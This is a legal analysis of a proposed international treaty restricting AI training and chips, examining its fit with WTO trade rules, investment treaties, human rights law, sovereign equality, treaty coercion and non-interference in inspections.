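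The Commission's conclusions do not remove this difficulty, because they leave the relative weight of specificity and date to be decided in context. They also advise against preferring the specific rule where this would frustrate the general rule's purpose or harm people whom the general rule protects. A newer date also carries little weight between treaties from different fields, such as trade and arms control. The Commission advises accommodating both treaties as far as possible, but this does not help a customs officer who must either release a crate of chips or hold it.

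### What the climate opinion means for AI

In 2025 the International Court of Justice considered whether a group of specialised treaties can displace the rest of international law. The UN General Assembly had asked it to advise on states' obligations concerning climate change. Some governments argued that only the climate treaties applied, because those treaties were careful compromises that older customary duties should not upset.

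The court rejected this argument in its opinion of 23 July 2025. A special rule excludes a general one only if there is an actual inconsistency between them or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. Dealing with the same subject is not enough. The judges found neither an inconsistency nor such an intention. The preambles of the climate treaties refer to other rules, and the states that wrote the treaties could have excluded those rules. The negotiators' careful balancing of the texts did not show that they intended to do so.

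States therefore keep their customary duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. As Wolters Kluwer's *Climate Change and International Law* explains, the treaties and the customary rules exist independently, and each can help determine what the other requires. The court added that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests, but does not guarantee, that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties. Verfassungsblog's *When Custom Binds All States* (2025) calls the unanimous opinion a landmark, although advisory opinions are not binding.

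By the same reasoning, an AI treaty would not become the only law on dangerous AI just because it was detailed. A state that kept every training run below the treaty's limit could still face a claim under customary law if it carelessly let a laboratory cause serious harm abroad. Drafters who wanted compliance with the treaty to be a complete defence would have to say so in the text. The opinion also makes it harder for supporters of a strict AI treaty to argue that the treaty implicitly set aside trade, investment or human rights law. The court specifically left room for trade and investment rules to apply to climate change.

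It is less clear that the customary duty to prevent harm covers the training of a dangerous model. The court traced the environmental duty to a broader principle from its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. It also rejected the argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border damage. Both points support extending the duty to AI. But the court demanded a stringent standard of care on climate partly because science had "indisputably established" the risk. Researchers disagree widely about the risk from superintelligence, so a tribunal might accept that the duty applies but require much less of governments.

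### Trade: refusing chips to non-parties

The MIRI draft includes a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties. It would also require parties to get the technical body's authorisation before selling non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. That rule would cover the main processors in modern phones and laptops, so it would affect far more trade than the controls on AI hardware.

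These controls conflict with two basic rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. Under Article I, a member that gives one country a trade advantage must give it to all other members, and this covers export procedures as well as imports. Article XI generally forbids members to ban exports or restrict them through licences. China lost disputes in 2012 and 2014 over its limits on raw material exports, including the rare earths used in electronics. If Brazil sued the Netherlands over refused chip equipment, the Netherlands could not use the AI treaty as a defence, because under Article 30(4) of the Vienna Convention only WTO rules govern their relations. It would need an exception in the GATT.

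A government could try to justify the ban under Article XX(b) of the GATT, which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". In a 2001 dispute over France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held that governments may choose their own level of protection and rely on a minority view held by qualified scientists. That would help a government acting on a risk that many experts dispute. But the government would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and that it was not discriminating unjustifiably between countries in the same position. If Brazil offered to accept the treaty's inspections without joining, and the technical body still refused, the ban would look like a penalty for not joining. The draft leaves room to avoid this problem because it creates only a presumption of denial.

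Article XXI(b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. These cover nuclear materials, traffic in arms and in goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, and action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades some governments, including the United States, argued that only the member invoking the exception could judge whether it applied.

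A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on the transit of its goods through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Once an emergency exists, a member has wide freedom to define its security interests, provided it does so in good faith and its measures are plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the test.

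In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that worldwide overproduction threatened its metal industries and so its security. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable in gravity to war, and that overproduction did not qualify. The United States appealed a month later to the Appellate Body, which had had too few members to hear cases since 2019. The rulings therefore never became binding, but a future panel would probably consider their reasoning.

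A general ban on selling chips to non-parties fits these tests badly. The Netherlands, for example, has no crisis with Brazil, and the MIRI draft would last indefinitely, whereas Article XXI(b) refers to action taken during an emergency. Supporters would answer that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that a warning sign might come too late for a ban to help. A panel could accept that as an essential security interest and still find no emergency in relations between states. The case for an emergency would be much stronger against a particular state that was racing to build superintelligence while others threatened to stop it.

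The provision on military supply could cover chips for a foreign army's laboratory. Parties could argue that it also covers chip exports to a country that refuses inspections, since nobody can tell which chips will reach its armed forces. But that argument would not easily justify refusing phone chips to every non-party.

Article XXI(c) covers only action a member takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter", such as a chip embargo ordered by the Security Council. The parties to an AI treaty cannot turn their own agreement into a Charter obligation by citing the Charter in its preamble or declaring that superintelligence threatens peace. Restricting chips on a Council recommendation would probably not be covered either, since members have no obligation to follow it.

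A government that lost at the WTO would not have to ship anything immediately, but if it kept the ban after a final ruling, the other side could seek permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs. This could happen even between two parties to the AI treaty. Under Article 30(4) the AI treaty governs their relations where it conflicts with WTO rules, but a WTO panel hears claims under WTO agreements and might refuse to accept the AI treaty as a defence.

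Asking the WTO for a waiver would be safer. The Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, requires participants to ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. In 2003 WTO members waived GATT Articles I and XI for these bans. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but the WTO normally decides by consensus. A country shut out of the chip trade would have far more reason to object than most countries had over diamonds.

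### Investment: closing or seizing a data centre

Suppose a foreign company owns a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips in a state that joins the AI treaty. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would be worth a little over $3 billion. The MIRI draft would let the company keep a large data centre and run existing models under inspection. But if the technical body could not verify how the chips were used, the state would have to make sure the company switched them off. The Executive Council could also order a party that had broken the treaty to give up AI hardware.

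More than 2,500 investment treaties are in force. Most let a foreign investor take the host state to arbitration without going through the investor's own government. They normally allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, under a fair procedure and with compensation. Expropriation can be indirect, as when a state destroys nearly all of an investment's value but leaves the owner with legal title. A company suing its own government could not use these treaties and would have to rely on domestic law.

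Tribunals do not treat every costly regulation as expropriation. In 2010 the American company Chemtura lost a claim against Canada, which had ended the use of the pesticide lindane on crops after a review linked to Canada's international commitments. The arbitrators accepted this as a genuine public health measure, and Chemtura had lost only a small part of its business. A ban on large training runs would probably be treated similarly if the data centre could still earn money by running existing models. An order to switch off every chip indefinitely would be harder to defend without compensation, because the owner could no longer use the equipment.

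A government that seized property outright would usually owe compensation, even if a treaty required the seizure. In 1978 Costa Rica took land from a largely American-owned company, Santa Elena, to expand a national park. Costa Rica disputed how much it owed and presented evidence of its international duties to protect the area. In 2000 a tribunal awarded the company $16 million, holding that the environmental purpose did not reduce the compensation due, even if the duty to protect the land came from international law.

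A company that had secretly trained an illegal model would have a weaker claim to compensation, since states can confiscate property as a penalty for lawbreaking. But the MIRI draft imposes the hardware penalty on states. If a government violated the treaty in a military laboratory and then surrendered chips belonging to an innocent cloud company, that company would have a strong case for compensation.

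Some investment treaties have security exceptions. In 2016 a tribunal ruled on India's cancellation of a contract that gave the company Devas access to satellite spectrum, the radio frequencies it needed for its services. Most of the arbitrators accepted that security needs justified taking 60 per cent of the spectrum, but found that India had unlawfully expropriated the rest. If a government closed a data centre with both civilian and military uses, a tribunal could similarly find that security needs justified only part of the closure.

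The default rules in Article 30 do little to prevent these claims, because the two treaties do not conflict. A state can close the data centre, as the AI treaty requires, and pay the owner, as the investment treaty requires. But the MIRI draft has no compensation fund, so a country that hosted many foreign data centres might owe billions for a measure that benefited everyone. Drafters could divide the cost among the parties, or agree on a valuation method before owners begin to sue.

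### Human rights: bans on research and publication

Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, officials would classify restricted AI research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research. Nobody could lawfully fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Restricted research includes work on training methods that greatly reduce the computation a powerful model needs, and on designs for more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if their work did not advance AI's general abilities.

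The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information of all kinds, which includes scientific papers. A second covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, protects everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom needed for research. Of the two leading parties in the MIRI draft, the United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second. Many other likely parties have ratified both.

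Article 30(4) generally gives a later treaty priority over an earlier one between states that have joined both. But these covenants protect individuals, and the International Law Commission warns that the rule should not undermine the rights of people who benefit from the earlier treaty. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not cite an agreement with the Iraqi government to justify handing over two prisoners who risked execution in Iraq. A government relying on a later AI treaty would therefore still have to show that the research ban was a lawful restriction under human rights law itself.

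A restriction on expression must pass tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. Legality requires a rule that is public and clear enough for people to follow, and that does not give officials unlimited discretion. The draft's ban on methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" is vague. The Director-General could also change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, so a researcher might lawfully submit a paper and find the next day that publishing it had become an offence. The draft partly addresses this by having officials answer questions about what is restricted, but it would also need published rules and some protection for people who acted before a change.

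A restriction must also be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security, public health or the rights of others. Preventing human extinction plainly qualifies, but it is harder to connect a particular publication to that danger. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the first covenant, expects governments to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. A paper showing how to cut the computation needed to train a model a hundredfold might meet that standard, since it would help others evade the training limits and nobody could withdraw it. Suppressing a paper that offered a small improvement would be much harder to justify. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 10 per cent or more. That supports taking the danger seriously, but it does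 not show which papers contribute to it.

Proportionality requires the least intrusive measure that would work. Before banning a whole field, governments could review sensitive papers ahead of publication or withhold key technical details. The ban on teaching is especially hard to justify if it covers methods that textbooks already explain. The draft also gives researchers no appeal to an independent court, although its dispute procedure lets states raise complaints. Article VIII as written would probably fail these tests, but a narrow ban on publishing a few dangerous methods, with prompt judicial review, would have a reasonable chance of passing them.

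The right to science gives governments somewhat more freedom to restrict research. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights endorsed taking precautions when research might cause serious and irreversible harm, even without full scientific certainty. The committee would still expect a state to consider what people lose when research stops, including possible medical advances. The MIRI draft reduces that loss by exempting specific applications and letting people use existing models.

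The closest American precedent is a 1979 case in which the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could suppress technical knowledge that private citizens had worked out for themselves. An AI research ban would raise that question again, and a treaty could not settle it, because American courts do not enforce treaty provisions that violate the Constitution.

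## Sovereign equality and unequal treaty roles

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and together they could amend the treaty for every other party. Because states may agree to unequal roles, and often have, a government outside the Council would have a weak legal argument that this breaches sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the Charter. It would have a much stronger argument for refusing to join because of the inequality.

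### What the principle covers

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter states that the UN "is based on the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", but does not define the phrase. The UN General Assembly defined it 25 years later in its *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), which lists six elements: states are juridically equal; each has the rights that come with full sovereignty; each must respect the legal personality of other states; the territorial integrity and political independence of every state are inviolable; each may choose its own political, social, economic and cultural systems; and each must perform its international obligations in good faith and live in peace with other states.

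Juridical equality means equal legal capacity. Tuvalu can make treaties and bring claims just as the United States can, and a court must apply the same law to both. Juridical equality does not require the two to have the same duties, or the same number of votes in every organisation they join.

Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, describe how newly independent countries tried during the 1960s to add to the declaration a right to dispose freely of their natural resources. Another proposal would have guaranteed equal participation in international institutions and multilateral treaties. Neither proposal won consensus, so the final text omits both. A state that wants a seat on an AI council therefore cannot claim that the declaration promises one.

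### Accepting a limit as an exercise of sovereignty

The classic case on sovereignty and treaty obligations arose in March 1921, when German officials refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, which connects the North Sea with the Baltic. The ship, chartered by a French company, was carrying munitions and artillery supplies to the Polish military mission in Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, and its neutrality orders banned the transit of arms to either side. But Article 380 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* lost eleven days waiting and two more sailing around Denmark, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany.

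Germany argued that the right to stop such a cargo was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not have given up in advance. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected this argument and ordered Germany to pay compensation. A treaty obligation restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but the judges refused to regard accepting one as an abandonment of sovereignty. They held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

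By this reasoning, a government that accepted a limit on AI training would be exercising its sovereignty. It also could not escape the limit by passing a law on technological independence, just as Germany's neutrality orders could not override the peace treaty.

The court did accept that judges should read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly in case of doubt, but it found no doubt in Article 380. Later judges have given this idea less weight. In 2009, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan River, the International Court of Justice declined to assume from the outset that such clauses should be read narrowly. A small party to the MIRI draft therefore could not count on a tribunal to interpret the Council's powers narrowly.

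### Unequal roles that states have accepted

The Charter itself contains the best-known inequality, the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members. Smaller states objected to it in 1945. Koskenniemi and Kari quote the Dutch government's complaint that the plan invited smaller states to "perpetuate and legalise" an inferiority that had until then existed only in fact. Turkey thought the General Assembly should have the last word on peace and security. But the great powers would not join without the veto, and the others reluctantly accepted it in return for a security organisation with a broad membership.

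The NPT divides its parties into two classes according to whether they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, which makes them nuclear-weapon states. They have no deadline for giving up their weapons, but Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and Article IV promises them peaceful nuclear technology. India has never joined, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Even so, Scher and colleagues count 191 parties.

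The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the NPT's inspections, has a 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and by region, and the agency's full membership elects another 22. Technical leadership thus earns a state a seat but not a veto. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela's vote against would have blocked the finding if the Board had needed consensus.

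Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates this Board, but it has more in common with the Security Council, because each Executive Council member has a veto and seats depend on power. It is also more exclusive than the Security Council, where seven of the ten elected members can stop a resolution by withholding their support. Under the MIRI draft, states outside the Executive Council could not block anything.

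| Treaty | States with a special role | Whom an amendment binds | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Five permanent members of the Security Council | All members, once two-thirds ratify, including those five | No clause |
| NPT | Five nuclear-weapon states | Only parties that ratify it | Three months' notice |
| IAEA Statute | Technically advanced states, which receive Board seats | All members, once two-thirds accept it | Written notice, including when a member rejects an amendment |
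| Chemical Weapons Convention | None with a permanent seat or veto | All parties, if none votes against it and all that voted for it ratify | 90 days' notice |
| MIRI draft | United States and China at first | All parties, once the Council agrees | 12 months' notice, with removal or disabling of chips |

### How the Council could change the treaty

The default rules on amendment protect every party. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, anyone proposing to amend a multilateral treaty must notify all the contracting states, and each has a right to take part in the decision and in negotiating the new text. An amendment does not bind a party that does not join it, and the old text continues to govern relations between that party and the others.

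These rules apply only "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and many treaties do, because the default can leave parties with different versions of the same obligations. That would be a problem for a training limit, because if thirty parties lowered the limit and ten refused, companies could move their training runs to those ten.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this with two procedures. Under Article XV, an amendment to the main text passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against. It takes effect for everyone once all the states that voted for it have ratified it. A party that abstains can therefore be bound by a rule it never approved, but any party can block an amendment by voting no. Technical changes to the annexes are easier to make. If the 41-member Executive Council recommends one, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the proposal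 goes to a conference of all the parties. The parties used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals.

The MIRI draft also separates technical changes from amendments, but the Council controls both. Council members must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but may then adopt them without anyone else's approval. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but their text requires only the consensus of the Council, which at first means the agreement of two governments.

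Other parties would have a voice in some matters. Each would appoint a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the Council could invite selected governments to its debates. None of these roles includes a vote on the treaty's text. Other parties would not pay for the treaty's regular budget, which the Council's members would fund.

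The Council's members would also have some protection from the treaty's enforcement. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. The two countries would still check each other's larger training runs.

All this is lawful if states agree to it. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own amendment procedure, and a state that ratifies the MIRI draft consents in advance to changes made under that draft's procedure. The state's constitution might require parliament to approve each change, but under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, the state can rely on such a rule to invalidate its consent only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance.

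Article XIV of the draft lets the Council make revisions only "as necessary to ensure its purposes are achieved". An amendment that let the United States and China resume large training runs while everyone else stayed under the limit would be very hard to justify on those terms. It would exceed the power the parties had granted, and they could lawfully refuse to recognise it. But the draft sends disputes to the Council itself, so the complaint would go to the two governments that had adopted the amendment.

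### The price of leaving

A party that dislikes an amendment could withdraw. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft lets a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice.

During that year, the departing state must cooperate with efforts to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must permanently disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or send it abroad to a place the Council has approved. The same applies to other equipment that could help create superintelligence, including advanced chip-making machines. A country with 20,000 H100s would lose chips worth about $625 million at the 2025 price. For South Korea, withdrawal could mean dismantling much of its semiconductor industry.

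Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They defend the conditions by pointing to North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite Security Council sanctions. A state that could join the AI treaty, collect the benefits and leave with its data centres intact might be only months from a dangerous training run. The conditions are lawful, since Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party withdraw in conformity with the treaty's own provisions.

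The draft does not settle what happens if a state gives notice, waits a year and keeps its chips. It requires the state to give them up but does not expressly make withdrawal depend on this. The more natural reading is that the state would then be a non-party that had breached the treaty before leaving. The other parties could still hold it responsible for the breach, because withdrawal does not normally cancel obligations that were already due. They might argue instead that it had never left. NPT parties have had a similar disagreement about North Korea since 2003, when it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, relying on a notice it had suspended ten years earlier.

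The MIRI draft's amendment and withdrawal rules are harsher together than either is alone. A member of the IAEA that cannot accept a change to the agency's statute may simply leave. Under the draft, a party that cannot accept an amendment would have to obey it for a year and then hand over or disable its hardware.

### Whether inequality makes a treaty invalid

Article 42 of the Vienna Convention allows states to challenge a treaty's validity only on the grounds the convention lists, which do not include unequal terms. Sovereign equality is also not on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms. Article 103 of the Charter would not help a dissatisfied party, because Article 2(1) does not oblige UN members to give each other equal votes in other organisations.

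China knows the opposing argument from its own history. In the nineteenth century, foreign powers used war and threats to make it open ports and exempt their citizens from its courts, and Chinese governments later argued that such "unequal treaties" should not last. In 1926 China ended an 1865 treaty with Belgium that gave only Belgium the right to seek revisions. Belgium took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, but the two countries negotiated a new treaty and the court never ruled on the merits. Other states would face the same kind of rule under the MIRI draft, which lets only some parties revise the treaty.

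An AI treaty with unequal roles would be unlawful only for some other reason. It could conflict with a peremptory norm, its Council could exceed its powers, or the parties could have obtained a state's consent by unlawful means.

### When pressure cancels consent

Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if somebody obtains it by coercing the state's negotiator, for example by threatening to harm the negotiator's family. Article 52 covers coercion of the state itself, and makes a treaty void if other states obtained it by using or threatening force contrary to the Charter's principles.

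In Berlin in March 1939, German leaders used both kinds of coercion to make the elderly Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, sign a document placing the Czech lands under German protection. They put him under intense personal pressure and threatened to bomb Prague.

Coercion has stricter consequences than most other defects in a state's consent. A state that discovers fraud can lose its right to object if it keeps acting as though the treaty were valid, but Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply this rule to coercion. Under Article 44, a coerced state also cannot keep some clauses and reject others. If one state's consent to a multilateral treaty is invalid, the treaty can still bind the other parties.

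A state that claims it was forced into a treaty needs evidence. In 1961, after clashes between British warships and Icelandic patrol boats, Iceland agreed that disputes over its fishing limits could go to the International Court of Justice. When Britain sued in 1972, Iceland suggested that it had agreed under pressure from the Royal Navy. The court accepted that a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but it would not act on a vague charge without evidence. It found that the two governments had negotiated freely.

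Economic pressure does not make a treaty void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention. At the conference that adopted the convention, nineteen states, nearly all from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed to extend "force" to economic and political pressure. For a poor country, the loss of aid or of its main export market could leave as little choice as a military threat. Western governments replied that nobody could draw a clear line between coercion and hard bargaining, so a state might escape almost any treaty it had made with a richer partner. The sponsors did not press their proposal to a vote. In return, the conference adopted a separate declaration that condemns military, political and economic pressure in treaty-making but does not invalidate any agreement.

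Under this compromise, a government that joined an AI treaty because it would otherwise get no advanced chips would still have given valid consent. Scher and colleagues expect to attract reluctant states with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and mention economic sanctions as a stronger tool. Such sanctions might breach trade agreements or the duty of non-interference, but that would not release the government from the AI treaty.

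Threats of military action are different because they can void a country's consent to a treaty. Suppose the Council told a country to ratify within 30 days or lose its largest data centre to an air strike. The country's consent would be void if the strike would violate the Charter.

The draft contains no such ultimatum, although it envisions Protective Actions against states outside the treaty. Its defenders could argue that a state can avoid attack without joining, by not trying to build superintelligence, and that joining would not bring immunity because parties also face Protective Actions. This is a good answer for a country without a large AI programme, but it is less convincing for one that trains models above the draft's limits, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training on that scale is an attempt to build superintelligence. Such a state could say it signed because the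 text threatened its laboratories.

The same problem could arise when a state leaves. According to Article XV of the draft, giving up chips helps to avoid Protective Actions. A departing state that surrenders its hardware is carrying out a treaty it already accepted, so Article 52 would not excuse it from doing so. But if the Council unlawfully threatened force to make the state sign a new agreement after its departure, that agreement would be void.

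### Two governments or a seat for everyone

The drafters' first argument for a small council is speed. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given level of AI ability requires, so a computation limit that was safe at ratification could soon be too high. Large memberships rarely act that quickly. The parties to the NPT have never amended it. In 1999 IAEA members approved enlarging its Board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

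Scher and colleagues also argue that power over the treaty should reflect power over AI. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and neither would stop without assurance that the other would too. Requiring both to agree also protects the limits, because neither government can relax them alone under pressure from its own companies. Scher and colleagues expect states to negotiate who joins the Council, and suggest that other states with particular leverage over AI might gain seats.

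Their own estimates show why other states have bargaining power. They think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without global enforcement, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore need the cooperation of many countries that had no vote.

Many of those countries want one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He was speaking at the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization by 29 states, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam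 signed its founding agreement two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

That agreement commits the organisation to "extensive consultation", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call, so it would be awkward for his government to tell fellow members that Beijing and Washington would decide the most important rules between themselves.

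Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. He predicts that most states will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". His model is the NPT, under which states accept restrictions in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology, but he warns that many developing countries believe they never received what it promised. He wants a bargain on AI to include support for regional computing centres and for adapting open models to local needs.

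Stauffacher would also confine the binding rules to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that show abilities well beyond earlier systems. His range begins a hundred times above the MIRI ceiling, so most countries would give up very little. That is too high for the purpose of the MIRI text, which is to stop training well before anyone produces a dangerous model. The stricter MIRI limits would still allow some of the access he wants. A ministry could adapt an existing model to a national language without permission if it used less than 10^22 FLOP. Above that level, it would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the lack of a vote would become a disadvantage.

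The need for speed justifies less of the Council's power than the drafters claim. The Director-General's 30-day emergency power already allows quick changes to the training limits, and amendments to the treaty's structure are rarely so urgent. The drafters could leave emergency limits to a small council and require a vote of all the parties, including the United States and China, to change the amendment rule, the Council's membership or the terms of withdrawal.

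The companion version of the draft has a larger council, with 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states that the other parties elect by region. It decides by majority, so no member has a veto. Smaller states would find this easier to accept, but the United States and China might not, because a majority could outvote them on inspections of their own laboratories.

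The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, offers a more modest precedent. Its covenant entitled any country without a seat on the League's council to sit as a member whenever the council discussed a matter that specially affected that country. Under a similar rule, the Netherlands would join the Executive Council for a decision on exports of Dutch chip-making machines. If the Executive Council still decided by consensus, the Dutch government could block a ban on its own exports, so the drafters would probably have to let temporary members join the discussion but not veto the decision.

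## Non-interference, inspections and economic pressure

A country without a seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council would still have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Its government might object that this interferes in its internal affairs. A government outside the treaty might make the same objection to sanctions. Governments that object in this way often confuse two rules, one that limits the UN and one that limits states.

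### Two separate rules

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace. A government therefore could not use Article 2(7) to resist sanctions that the Security Council had ordered over a secret training run.

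The exception in Article 2(7) does not cover recommendations, but UN bodies have seldom accepted that debating a subject or making a recommendation amounts to intervention. In 1946 India complained to the General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. South Africa invoked Article 2(7), but the Assembly still adopted a resolution, which referred to agreements the two governments had already made on the subject.

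The MIRI draft's coalition would be separate from the UN, so Article 2(7) would not limit its Council or its inspectors. A government that objected to them would have to rely on the customary duty of non-interference between states, which the Charter does not spell out. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. American forces and agents had mined Nicaraguan ports, and the United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government.

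In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice set a two-part test. Interference is unlawful if it concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion to influence that decision. The court held, by twelve votes to three, that American support for the contras met both conditions. Nicaragua did not have to prove that the United States wanted to overthrow its government, because an attempt to force a change of policy was enough. Criticism and persuasion, even if unwelcome, do not breach the duty of non-interference.

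### When a domestic matter becomes international

Rules on what a laboratory may train or a scientist may publish look like domestic matters, but an advisory opinion from 1923 explains how a treaty can change that. According to the University of Melbourne's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, France and the local authorities in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco issued decrees on nationality in November 1921. Many people born there automatically became French if one parent was also born there. Some of them were British subjects, and Britain asked for arbitration.

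France refused, and Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. The League's covenant prevented the Council from making recommendations on a matter that international law left solely to one state. The two governments agreed to ask the Permanent Court of International Justice whether nationality was such a matter.

The court accepted that, in principle, each state decides who its nationals are. But a state's obligations to other states can restrict that freedom. Britain relied on treaties with Morocco from 1856 and Tunis from 1875, and France replied that these had lapsed. Settling that argument required international law, so the dispute was no longer solely domestic. The court did not decide whether France had broken the treaties. It called the boundary of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop, according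 to the University of Melbourne.

A state that ratified a training limit could therefore no longer claim that large training runs on its territory were solely its own concern, though only the other parties could hold it to this. States can make such commitments however sensitive the subject. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice saw no obstacle to a state binding itself by agreement even on whether to hold free elections.

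However, the promise must be legally binding. The United States argued that Nicaragua's new government had promised elections to the Organization of American States in 1979. The court found that the government had made only a political pledge. It added that, even if the pledge had been binding, only the organisation could have monitored it, because Nicaragua had not made it to the United States. A summit declaration on AI would face the same difficulty. The MIRI draft avoids it by expressly giving the United States and China the right to verify compliance independently.

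### What the parties would be consenting to

Measures that a state has freely accepted do not coerce it. But consent covers only what the state agreed to, and inspectors who go further can violate its sovereignty.

Routine monitoring of data centres would be lawful because the parties would have consented to it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties accept continuous checks on how large clusters of AI chips are used. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and re-running a sample of the declared work to check that the operator described it honestly. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities.

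A more troubling permitted method is installing mechanisms that let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if the coalition cannot verify compliance. A party would have consented to this, but only for that purpose. If the Council threatened to disable a country's chips during an unrelated trade dispute, it would exceed that consent and probably breach the duty of non-interference, because it would be coercing the country over a matter the treaty left it free to decide.

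The MIRI draft sets a 24-hour deadline for access in challenge inspections and limits them to 20 a year in any one party's territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site, and the host may cover sensitive equipment. But an inspection is easier to start under that convention, because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft requires every member of its Executive Council to approve.

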